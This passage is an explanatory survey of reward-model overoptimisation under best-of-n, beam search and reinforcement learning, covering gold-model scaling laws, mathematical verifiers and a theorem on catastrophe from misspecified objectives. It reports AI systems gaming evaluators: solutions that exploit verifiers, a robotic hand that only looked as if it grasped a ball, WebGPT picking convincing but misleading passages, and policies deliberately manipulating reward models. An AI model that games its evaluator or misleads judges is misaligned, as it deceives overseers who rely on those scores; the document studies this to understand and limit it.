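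Measuring win rate instead of expected true score makes best-of-n near-optimal again. In Huang and colleagues' hard cases, a few outputs that the base policy almost never produces have a large true score. Missing those outputs greatly lowers the expected score but hardly affects the win rate, because beating a typical answer by a wide margin counts no more than beating it narrowly.

Overoptimisation still occurs under the new measure, because n·ε_pw grows with n. In the example with three kinds of answer, the win rate rises from 50% with one sample to 91% with 38, then falls to 35% with 1,000.

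Sriraman and Block propose a repair that draws n outputs, keeps the fraction 1/M with the highest proxy scores, and returns one of those at random. Their guarantee for this variant no longer gets worse as n grows, because the strength of selection depends only on M. In the example, choosing from the top tenth brings the expected true score towards 0.98 as n grows, above the best-of-n peak of 0.91. Choosing from the top thousandth brings it to −1, because every output in that group is flawed. A developer still has to pick M without seeing the true score.

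Win rate suits a chatbot whose answers differ mildly in quality, but it doesn't measure how bad a failure is. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time has a win rate of 99%, however severe the disaster. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error puts no general limit on the loss of expected true score, so their win-rate result offers little reassurance where the size of a failure matters.

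### A judge with the wrong target

The bounds above give scaling laws with unspecified constants. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) study a model simple enough to give a formula for the best number of samples. The base policy answers a question with a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The evaluator, called the judge, scores each answer by minus its squared distance from a target, which may differ from the correct number. The system draws n answers and picks one at random with weights proportional to e^(score/T). Lowering the temperature T favours high scores more strongly, and as T approaches 0 the procedure becomes best-of-n.

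If the judge's target is close enough to the correct answer, the expected squared error falls with every extra sample. If the target is far off and T is low enough, the error falls and then rises. Halder and Pehlevan derive the turning point for gentle selection, where T is much larger than s². Their formula simplifies when the base policy is right on average and the judge's target is a distance d from the correct answer:

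best n ≈ (4/3) · t* / (t* − t), where t = T/(2s²) and t* = 3·(1 + d²/s²).

When t is above t*, more samples always help. For a judge whose target is three standard deviations off, t* = 30. The best number of samples for this judge is about 4 at t = 20 and about 14 at t = 27, so gentler selection (a higher t) supports more search.

With gentle selection, a judge this wrong helps very little and does almost no harm. At t = 20, four samples cut the error from 1 to 0.972, in units of s², and unlimited samples raise it only to 0.973. With best-of-n, which selects sharply, the answers move all the way to the same judge's target as n grows, and the error rises to 9.

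Search can find better answers with a judge whose target is slightly wrong than with a perfect judge. If the base policy tends to guess too low, a judge with a slightly high target corrects the bias, and the ideal overshoot grows with T.

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in slides for the paper's conference presentation, give a more general condition for gentle selection to help, which is that higher scores go with smaller losses. The best number of samples can be finite if losses also tend to be larger on outputs whose scores are far from the average in either direction. Similarly, Yano and colleagues found that best-of-n eventually fails when scores are more spread out for wrong answers than for correct ones.

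To test whether language models behave similarly, Halder and Pehlevan had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used Mistral-7B-Instruct, given a simple prompt, as the judge. At a fixed temperature, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. They treat this as qualitative support only, because nobody can measure d or s directly in a language model.

In the solvable model, best-of-n with a perfect judge makes the squared error fall as 1/n², so doubling the samples removes three quarters of it. With a strong step-by-step verifier on GSM8K, the error rate fell only as n^(−0.187) for Llama-3-8B and n^(−0.063) for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, so doubling the samples removes about 12% and 4% of the errors, respectively. Halder and Pehlevan attribute the slow decline to poor coverage near the right answers, which limits search even when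 the evaluator is nearly ideal.

### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

In all these results, the worst outcome is a bad answer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, March 2026) consider an agent that acts in the world and ask when a misspecified objective leads to something much worse. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. A designer can use such an objective to reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent may find methods the designer would never have allowed.

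Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two reference levels. The contemporary value is the best expected true score of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the true score that results when a fully capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to human wishes, such as the output of an untrained reward model. That agent might rearrange the world into whatever configuration scores highly on its objective. They expect the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

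The argument therefore mostly assumes that simple or random behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues motivate this assumption with examples like the robot, and with a coding agent for an electricity grid that would need considerable skill to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. They write that the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy objective must contain about the true one for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold:

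information ≥ (1/p) · KL( v ‖ b ).

Here v is the safety threshold and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. KL is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The attainability p is the best chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. If the proxy contains less information than this bound, expected performance is catastrophic.

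The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then knows the environment fully and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. It also assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, and that which outcomes the agent can bring about is independent of which ones people value.

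A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the rest are unsafe. All outcomes are divided at random into a million equal groups, and the environment determines which one the agent can reach. The designer doesn't know which group that will be, so the proxy has to work in all of them.

Within one group, the agent goes for the outcome with the highest proxy score. If the proxy contains no information about that group, this outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. Raising the figure to 90% takes at least

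0.9·log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits.

Because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, and the requirements add up to 8.5 million bits. A human choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 8.5 million comparisons.

That is a lot of comparisons, but only about a megabyte of data. The amount of data the theorem requires becomes impractical when attainability is much lower. For the grid-managing agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of attainability in any real system.

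They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that trades off the proxy score against staying close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. So moderate optimisation can be useful even when unlimited optimisation of the same proxy would be catastrophic, though the theorem does not help a designer find the right level.

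### How realistic the conditions are

The least realistic assumption is that outcomes are independent. People train reward models because judgements about some answers carry over to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same true score and the scores of different clusters are unrelated. The result then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that this may be no higher than the chance of reaching a single outcome, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow clusters. But if the evaluator has learned a broad category of safe outcomes that an agent can reach half the time, the same calculation gives a requirement of only 17 bits. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how broadly evaluators generalise, which the theorem takes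 as given.

It is also doubtful that what is attainable is independent of what people value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that the world's present state contains much information about human preferences, because people have shaped the world and evolved to suit it. If that history also makes good outcomes easier to reach than bad ones, the independence condition fails.

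The same paper replaces the reference levels with ones that are easier to interpret. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the orthogonal value is that of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In Minecraft, for instance, the baseline might be a city that a player has spent years building, and the orthogonal case a random arrangement of blocks. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, so a robot that breaks a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe. This definition makes catastrophe more precise, but it adds no evidence that capable agents would cause one.

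The theorem also does not apply if the designer can revise the objective. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy as the agent acts, through feedback and questions about outcomes it is unsure of. A fixed evaluator is not updated during a search, so the condition that the objective stays fixed holds for the systems considered here. However, a reward model that scores the text of an answer is scoring something closer to an action than to an outcome, and its score need not depend on what the answer causes.

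Inference-time search is furthest from meeting the condition that the optimiser be fully capable. Best-of-n chooses among the base policy's own outputs and can make none of them more than n times as likely. If the base policy writes a catastrophic plan once in a billion answers, a search over 1,000 samples returns one at most once in a million searches, however highly the evaluator scores it. This protection weakens in proportion to the number of samples, and it depends on the base policy rarely writing such plans. A model that already plans capably towards harmful outcomes may write them far more often. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a system with frozen weights is safe.

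## Experiments in which the true score is known

Finding a real evaluator's turning point requires the true scores of outputs at many search budgets. For open-ended answers, getting those scores normally means asking people. It takes about 2,500 human comparisons to tell a 52% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence, and a full curve needs a similar measurement at every budget for every evaluator.

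Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people. It labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller evaluators, and it scored the answers that search with those evaluators returned. Its score is the true score by definition, so finding the true score of any output takes one more run of the gold model. Like ordinary reward models, the smaller evaluators are imperfect because they have limited capacity and are trained on a limited number of labels.

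### The founding experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the evaluators had between 3 million and 3 billion. The base policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human-written answers to a wide range of instructions. The base policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons and kept a tenth for testing the evaluators. They then ran best-of-n with each evaluator and recorded the proxy and gold scores of the responses it selected. They set the base policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations.

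Running best-of-n afresh for every value of n would waste most of the samples. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had given a better method in *WebGPT*, their paper on the question-answering system of that name. Draw one pool of N answers, sort them from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and consider every possible subset of n. The answer in position i wins in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated true score of best-of-n is therefore

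Σ [ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) ] · (gold score of answer i), summed over i from n to N.

With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. One pool gives the whole curve, but the estimate gets noisier as n approaches N, because it then depends on only the top few answers per prompt.

Gao and colleagues published the answers that a 12-million-parameter evaluator scored highest for one prompt, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water.

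| Samples (n) | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A borehole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search selected the right answer at 10 samples but had switched to a wrong one by 30. Scores for single prompts jump around like this, but the average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

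### A law for best-of-n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

R = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β are numbers fitted to each evaluator. They chose this formula by trying several on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Only then did they run the search up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve fitted to the earlier data predicted the new scores well.

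The slope of R, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β. R therefore peaks at a KL divergence of α²/4β², where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the maximum.) The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
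| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Sixty-four samples achieve 92% of the best possible gain, and using 43 times the optimal number loses only 7% of that gain. With these values, searching past the peak wastes a lot of computing power but does limited damage.

The location of the peak is much more sensitive to β than its height is. Raising β from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the best score from 1.25 to 1.0 and moves the peak from 1,400 samples to about 150. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the best score and moves the peak to about 200 billion samples, far beyond any practical search. A modest difference between two evaluators can therefore determine whether anyone ever sees a decline, which may help explain why Gui and colleagues found so few declines.

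The linear term matches what independent normal noise would produce. In the earlier example with equal variances for quality and noise, the winner's true score is 0.92 to 0.94 times d at 10, 100 and 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. A commenter on leogao's forum post about the paper doubted that the effects separate so neatly, and leogao, the paper's lead author, agreed that the division is blurry unless the noise is independent.

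Both coefficients stay the same at every n, so for a given evaluator and base policy, one pair of numbers describes the budgets at which search helps and those at which it does harm. But the law is only a fitted curve, and nobody derived it from how reward models fail. It predicts that the gold score will fall without limit, which cannot happen if true scores have a minimum.

### Larger evaluators, more data and larger policies

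With a base policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 training comparisons, α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the evaluator's parameter count. β fell as evaluators grew, so larger evaluators were harder to exploit through search. The trends were regular enough for Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold score for different evaluator sizes.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no comparably clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, evaluators of every size were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues checked whether these evaluators just needed more training steps by comparing test losses, where guessing gives 0.693. New comparisons reduced the loss more than repeating the same ones did. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons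 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The relative benefit of a larger reward model and more training data differs between tasks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points and doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8. Nakano and colleagues found that data helped more, with gains of about 1.8 points from doubling the data and 0.4 from doubling the size.

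Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that evaluators with the same test loss reach the same gold score at n = 1,000, whatever their size and training data. If that were true in general, developers could use an ordinary accuracy test to predict how well an evaluator withstands search. But in calculations by Yano and colleagues, two evaluators with nearly the same accuracy can have very different turning points. Evaluators that share a design and learn from the same gold model may make similar errors, which would make test loss look more informative than it is.

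The larger of two base policies did not exploit the evaluator faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from search, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) covers more combinations of policy and evaluator size and finds that both sizes are strongly associated with the gold rating that trained models reach. That analysis fits six coefficients to 16 configurations, without repeated runs, and it concerns training against an evaluator, not best-of-n.

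### Reinforcement learning against the same evaluators

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time following

R = d·(α − β·log d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted evaluators of every size, and only β changed.

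Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect because each step starts from the previous step's policy, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but peaked at a higher gold score.

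This similarity suggests that overoptimisation depends more on the evaluator than on whether the optimiser changes any weights. It also suggests that some lessons carry over from one method to the other, though the effect of penalising KL divergence during training may not. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, so stopping early did just as well. leogao wrote that this result was sensitive to training settings and that he was less confident in it than in the others.

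### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the useful search budget depends on the evaluator's training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) addresses this question with a theorem and a larger version of the gold-model experiment.

Their theoretical model has a large collection of possible responses, whose true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses, which were chosen without knowledge of the true scores or the prompt. Given these results and the set of relevant responses, a policy picks one relevant response. Its average KL divergence from a base policy that has no information about the scores can be at most K nats.

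The amount of search sets one of two limits on how far the chosen response can exceed the average. Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by g takes at least g²/(2σ²) nats of search, so K nats can raise the average true score by at most σ·√(2K).

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only an average score. At best, the policy finds the highest-scoring of the 2pM responses it has information about, and the highest of m normally distributed scores exceeds the average by at most σ·√(2·log m). Combining the limits gives

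gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

More search can help while K is below log(1 + 2pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no information that would let further search find better responses. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like log(pM). Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so the recommended number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Suppose that one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons, the upper limit on the gain rises with more search until it levels off at 3.9σ, at 7.6 nats or about 5,400 samples. With ten times as much data, it levels off at about 54,000 samples, but the limit is only 4.5σ. Data and search both have steeply diminishing returns, and increasing one without the other eventually stops helping.

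Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is roughly attainable by taking √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which gives a complete ranking. About p·√(2M) of these responses are relevant to any given prompt, and the policy picks the highest-ranked relevant response it can reach within K nats. If p stays fixed while M and K become very large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Noisy labels change the constants at moderate sizes but not this result.

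For realistic amounts of data, the two bounds can be far apart. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, the procedure ranks 447 responses, only four or five of which are relevant to a typical prompt. Its gain is about 1σ, compared with the limit of 3.9σ, and about a dozen samples would use up the corresponding KL budget. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the search budget should grow with the data than to how large it should be.

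The theorem also does not explain why true scores fall. Its evaluator gives each response its expected true score given the comparisons. Choosing by that score never lowers the expected true score, so extra search is at worst useless. Search against real evaluators can lower true scores because these evaluators give confident scores to responses unlike any in their training data.

### Testing the data law

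Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model, and they trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. One base policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Pairing these responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each evaluator, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

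They then fitted this peak score with a + b·f(M), trying four functions f. With noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks for the smallest evaluator, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. Across all three evaluator sizes, √(log M) explained between 97% and 99%. When about a third of the labels were reversed at random, the variation it explained fell to about 95% or 96% for the two smaller evaluators.

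Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with exponential tilting, which approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It reweights all 8,192 responses by an exponential function of their proxy scores instead of returning the top-scoring one. The results were nearly identical, so the pattern does not depend on how best-of-n selects a response.

These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, which explained 99.0% for the smallest evaluator and did slightly better than √(log M) when that evaluator's labels were noisy. Over the range of data tested, a straight line in log M reproduces √(log M) almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, so fits to ten evaluators can hardly distinguish the two. For the two larger evaluators with noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better.

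The tests also concern the height of the peak, whereas the recommendation about search budgets concerns its location. The evaluators also differed in more than the amount of data. The one with 600 comparisons learned from two prompts in a single training step, while the one with 300,000 learned from 1,000 prompts in 500 steps. The control experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra steps alone would not explain the improvement, but the variety of prompts might matter as much as the number of comparisons.

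The assumption that true scores are normally distributed also held only approximately. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts and found that all four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The law fitted anyway, which is mildly reassuring about its use elsewhere.

### Best-of-n under human judges

A few early experiments used human judges instead of a gold model to measure best-of-n. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers sampled summaries of Reddit posts from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and selected among up to 2,048 of them. Human judges compared the selected summaries with ones by the people who wrote the posts. The researchers tested selection by three reward models and by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping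 at a smaller n, and the judges preferred its best summaries much less often than those the reward models selected.

The paper's best-known result is a curve from reinforcement learning on which heavy optimisation makes the reward model's score run opposite to human preference. One of the trained policies was 250 nats from its starting point, whereas best-of-2,048 moves only 6.6 nats. OpenAI later reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true score began to fall. Best-of-n tends to overoptimise at a smaller divergence than reinforcement learning does.

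The paper identifies some errors that a stronger search could exploit. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version less than two thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three quarters of the time. A smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. The larger model usually preferred the original, which fits the finding that larger evaluators withstand more search.

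Nakano and colleagues tested best-of-n on WebGPT. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, and preferred the version trained by reinforcement learning to the original 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than best-of-64 alone. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the original model and best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning.

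Nakano and colleagues also compared human judgement with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, which is close to a test of the gold-model approach. The second model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected its predictions to be too high at much larger n, because the search would eventually exploit errors that both models share. Best-of-64 is only 3.2 nats from the base policy, while the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues went to 10 nats.

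### What a gold model cannot show

In these experiments, the gold model's mistakes count as true quality. In the riddle example, it gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the recorded gold score rose when the search replaced the sponge, the right answer, with the pothole. If the gold model and the evaluator both overrate long or confident answers, search will find more such answers and the experiment will record an improvement. Gao and colleagues mention strong correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

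Errors shared by the gold model and the evaluator make search look safer than it is, but a gold model can also make it look more dangerous. The gold model may reward arbitrary features that no person values, and an evaluator that fails to learn this will select answers that have lower gold scores but are no worse.

leogao distinguishes three gaps between an evaluator and what people want. The evaluator may fit its training data imperfectly, it may be less accurate on outputs unlike that data, and the data may not reflect what people intended. A gold-model experiment captures the first two. It misses the third, which he thinks may contain most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal. One example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The human judges approved of what they saw, so a gold model that predicted their judgements perfectly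 would have approved too.

These experiments also don't show what happens when a base policy deliberately writes outputs to manipulate the evaluator. If the manipulation works only on the smaller evaluator, it will appear as overoptimisation, possibly at a much smaller search budget than a law fitted to weaker models would predict. If it also works on the gold model, both scores will rise and the result will count as a success.

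Using human judges would not fully solve this problem. WebGPT supports its answers with passages from web pages, and Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards choosing passages that judges find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in how the system tended to accept the assumptions built into a question, and they expected the problem to worsen with more capable models.

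## Mathematics problems with checkable answers

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers measure the true score without a gold model. A short program compares the last line of a solution with an answer key and records whether they match. Researchers can hide the key from the search, let a learned evaluator choose among the candidate solutions, and then use the key to see how well it chose.

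Most of these experiments use two datasets. GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and MATH has harder problems from high-school competitions. The answer keys are nearly always right. When contractors solved a sample of GSM8K problems again, they disagreed on 1.7% of them.

A more serious limitation is that the answer key covers only the final answer, which a solution can reach through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the automatic scores were too high at every number of samples tested, and that more search did not close the gap. False positives were more common on harder problems. The true score in the rest of this section therefore measures only whether the final answer is correct, which is slightly less than people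 want from a solution.

### Outcome and process verifiers

An outcome verifier learns from labels on whole solutions. A solution is labeled correct if its final answer matches the key, so labeling takes almost no work, but a solution that reaches the right answer by luck is also labeled correct. A process verifier learns from a label on each step, which requires either people to read the steps or many sampled continuations.

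Outcome and process verifiers are named for their training labels, and both can score an unfinished solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an outcome verifier to estimate, after every token, the chance that the solution will end with the right answer. Some process verifiers instead estimate whether the latest step is correct. The two estimates can differ a lot, because a correct step may bring the solution no closer to an answer.

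Scoring every token made the verifier harder to train at first but better in the end. The version that judged only complete solutions soon began to overfit, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected it was memorising final answers instead of learning to judge the reasoning.

### Best-of-n on grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier of the same size on those solutions. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters, so search improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

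Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of samples per problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples and fell beyond that. At 400 samples, best-of-n has moved about 5.0 nats from the base policy. They concluded that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of search. Gao and colleagues fitted their law to gold-model data about a year later.

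Two other results suggest what kind of mistakes the verifier made. A large model paired with a small verifier did much better than a small model paired with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the argument. Choosing the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions also helped. The best number of solutions to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. A vote helps if the top-scoring solutions are often wrong but reach different answers.

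### Beam search on competition problems

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared beam search with best-of-n on MATH in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, the published version of the 2024 paper that supplied the earlier description of beam search. Both methods used the same base policy, Google's language model PaLM 2-S*, and the same process verifier. Both added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

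Overall, beam search did better at small budgets and worse at large ones. Snell and colleagues sorted the test problems by difficulty, which made the reason clearer. They sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem from the base policy and divided the problems into five equal groups by how often it was right. They ran both methods on each group with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions.

On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, but best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search did better than best-of-n throughout. On the hardest group, neither method made meaningful progress.

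Search does the most harm on easy problems, even though the verifier is most reliable there. The base policy usually gets these problems right already, so extra search can improve little and mostly adds chances to find a wrong solution with a high score. The same thing happened in the example with three kinds of answer once nearly every search had found a good answer. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare, and a verifier that steers the search towards them helps more than its mistakes hurt.

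Snell and colleagues looked at solutions that beam search had produced by exploiting the verifier. In some, the model kept writing steps that repeated earlier ones and added almost no information. Others were too short, with only one or two steps. Both kinds of exploit look simple. The verifier may have scored them highly because a repeated step contains no new mistake to detect and a very short solution has few places for a mistake, but nobody tested these explanations.

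Accuracy also depended on the type of verifier and the rule for choosing the final answer. When Snell and colleagues used an outcome verifier and returned the single highest-scoring solution, accuracy fell at large budgets even without beam search. It held up better when they added together the scores of solutions that reached the same answer. The process verifier did well under either rule, and its lead over the outcome verifier grew with the number of samples, even though they used only its score for the last step. The labels on individual steps therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the verifier better at scoring whole solutions.

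With this verifier, lookahead search, which scores each step only after writing several more, did worse than the other methods for the same amount of computing power. Snell and colleagues got better results by choosing the method to suit the difficulty of the problem, which nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the samples. But estimating the difficulty took 2,048 samples per problem, which they left out of the comparison.

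### Correct solutions lost along the way

Search can fail when a wrong solution outscores a correct one. Beam search can also fail by dropping every partial solution that would have led to the right answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the second failure by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently and uses no verifier.

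They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH. For each model they trained an outcome verifier on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem and a process verifier on Math-Shepherd, a public collection of solutions with automatically generated step labels. They also trained versions of DeepSeekMath and its verifiers with one of MATH's difficulty levels left out, then tested them on that level.

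Their beam search keeps b partial solutions at each step, and the model writes eight continuations of each one. The search ends with b complete solutions, which they compared with b solutions from repeated sampling. They measured the solve rate, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is correct. They ran everything three times and averaged the results.

With one solution, beam search was clearly better than repeated sampling, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process verifier. Repeated sampling had overtaken it there by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with the outcome verifier, repeated sampling overtook beam search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

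The table gives the difference in DeepSeekMath's solve rate on MATH, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean beam search solved more problems. Neither the model nor the verifier had trained on problems at the levels in the last two columns.

| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, untrained | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
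| Outcome | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are largest on the harder levels, where guided search should help most, and they grow when the verifier was not trained on problems of that level. The process verifier did worse than the outcome verifier here, the opposite of what Snell and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, since Math-Shepherd is noisy and some of its steps have no labels. Neither type of verifier is better in general, and performance depends heavily on the quality of the labels.

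The comparison also favors beam search. Beam search generates eight continuations for every one it keeps, so producing 32 finished solutions requires roughly eight times as much generated text as 32 independent samples. With equal compute, repeated sampling would overtake beam search even sooner.

To find out why beam search fell behind, Yu and colleagues examined the problems it failed to solve when it used the outcome verifier to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the model complete every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any completion reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if the model wrote no valid candidate at some step, and to selection if valid candidates were available but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and the problems. These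 figures are somewhat uncertain, because a few completions can miss a valid candidate and a lucky one can make a bad candidate look valid.

Selection failed most often at steps where valid candidates were rare. As the number of candidate first steps grew to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the chance that the verifier's top choices included one barely rose and sometimes fell.

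In another test, Yu and colleagues picked candidates almost at random, giving very little weight to the verifier's scores. This kept at least one valid candidate more often than taking the eight with the highest scores, by 6 percentage points on MATH and 11 on the levels that the verifier had not trained on. A verifier can be better than chance at judging single candidates and still be worse than chance at keeping a valid one, if the eight it scores highest are similar and share the same flaw.

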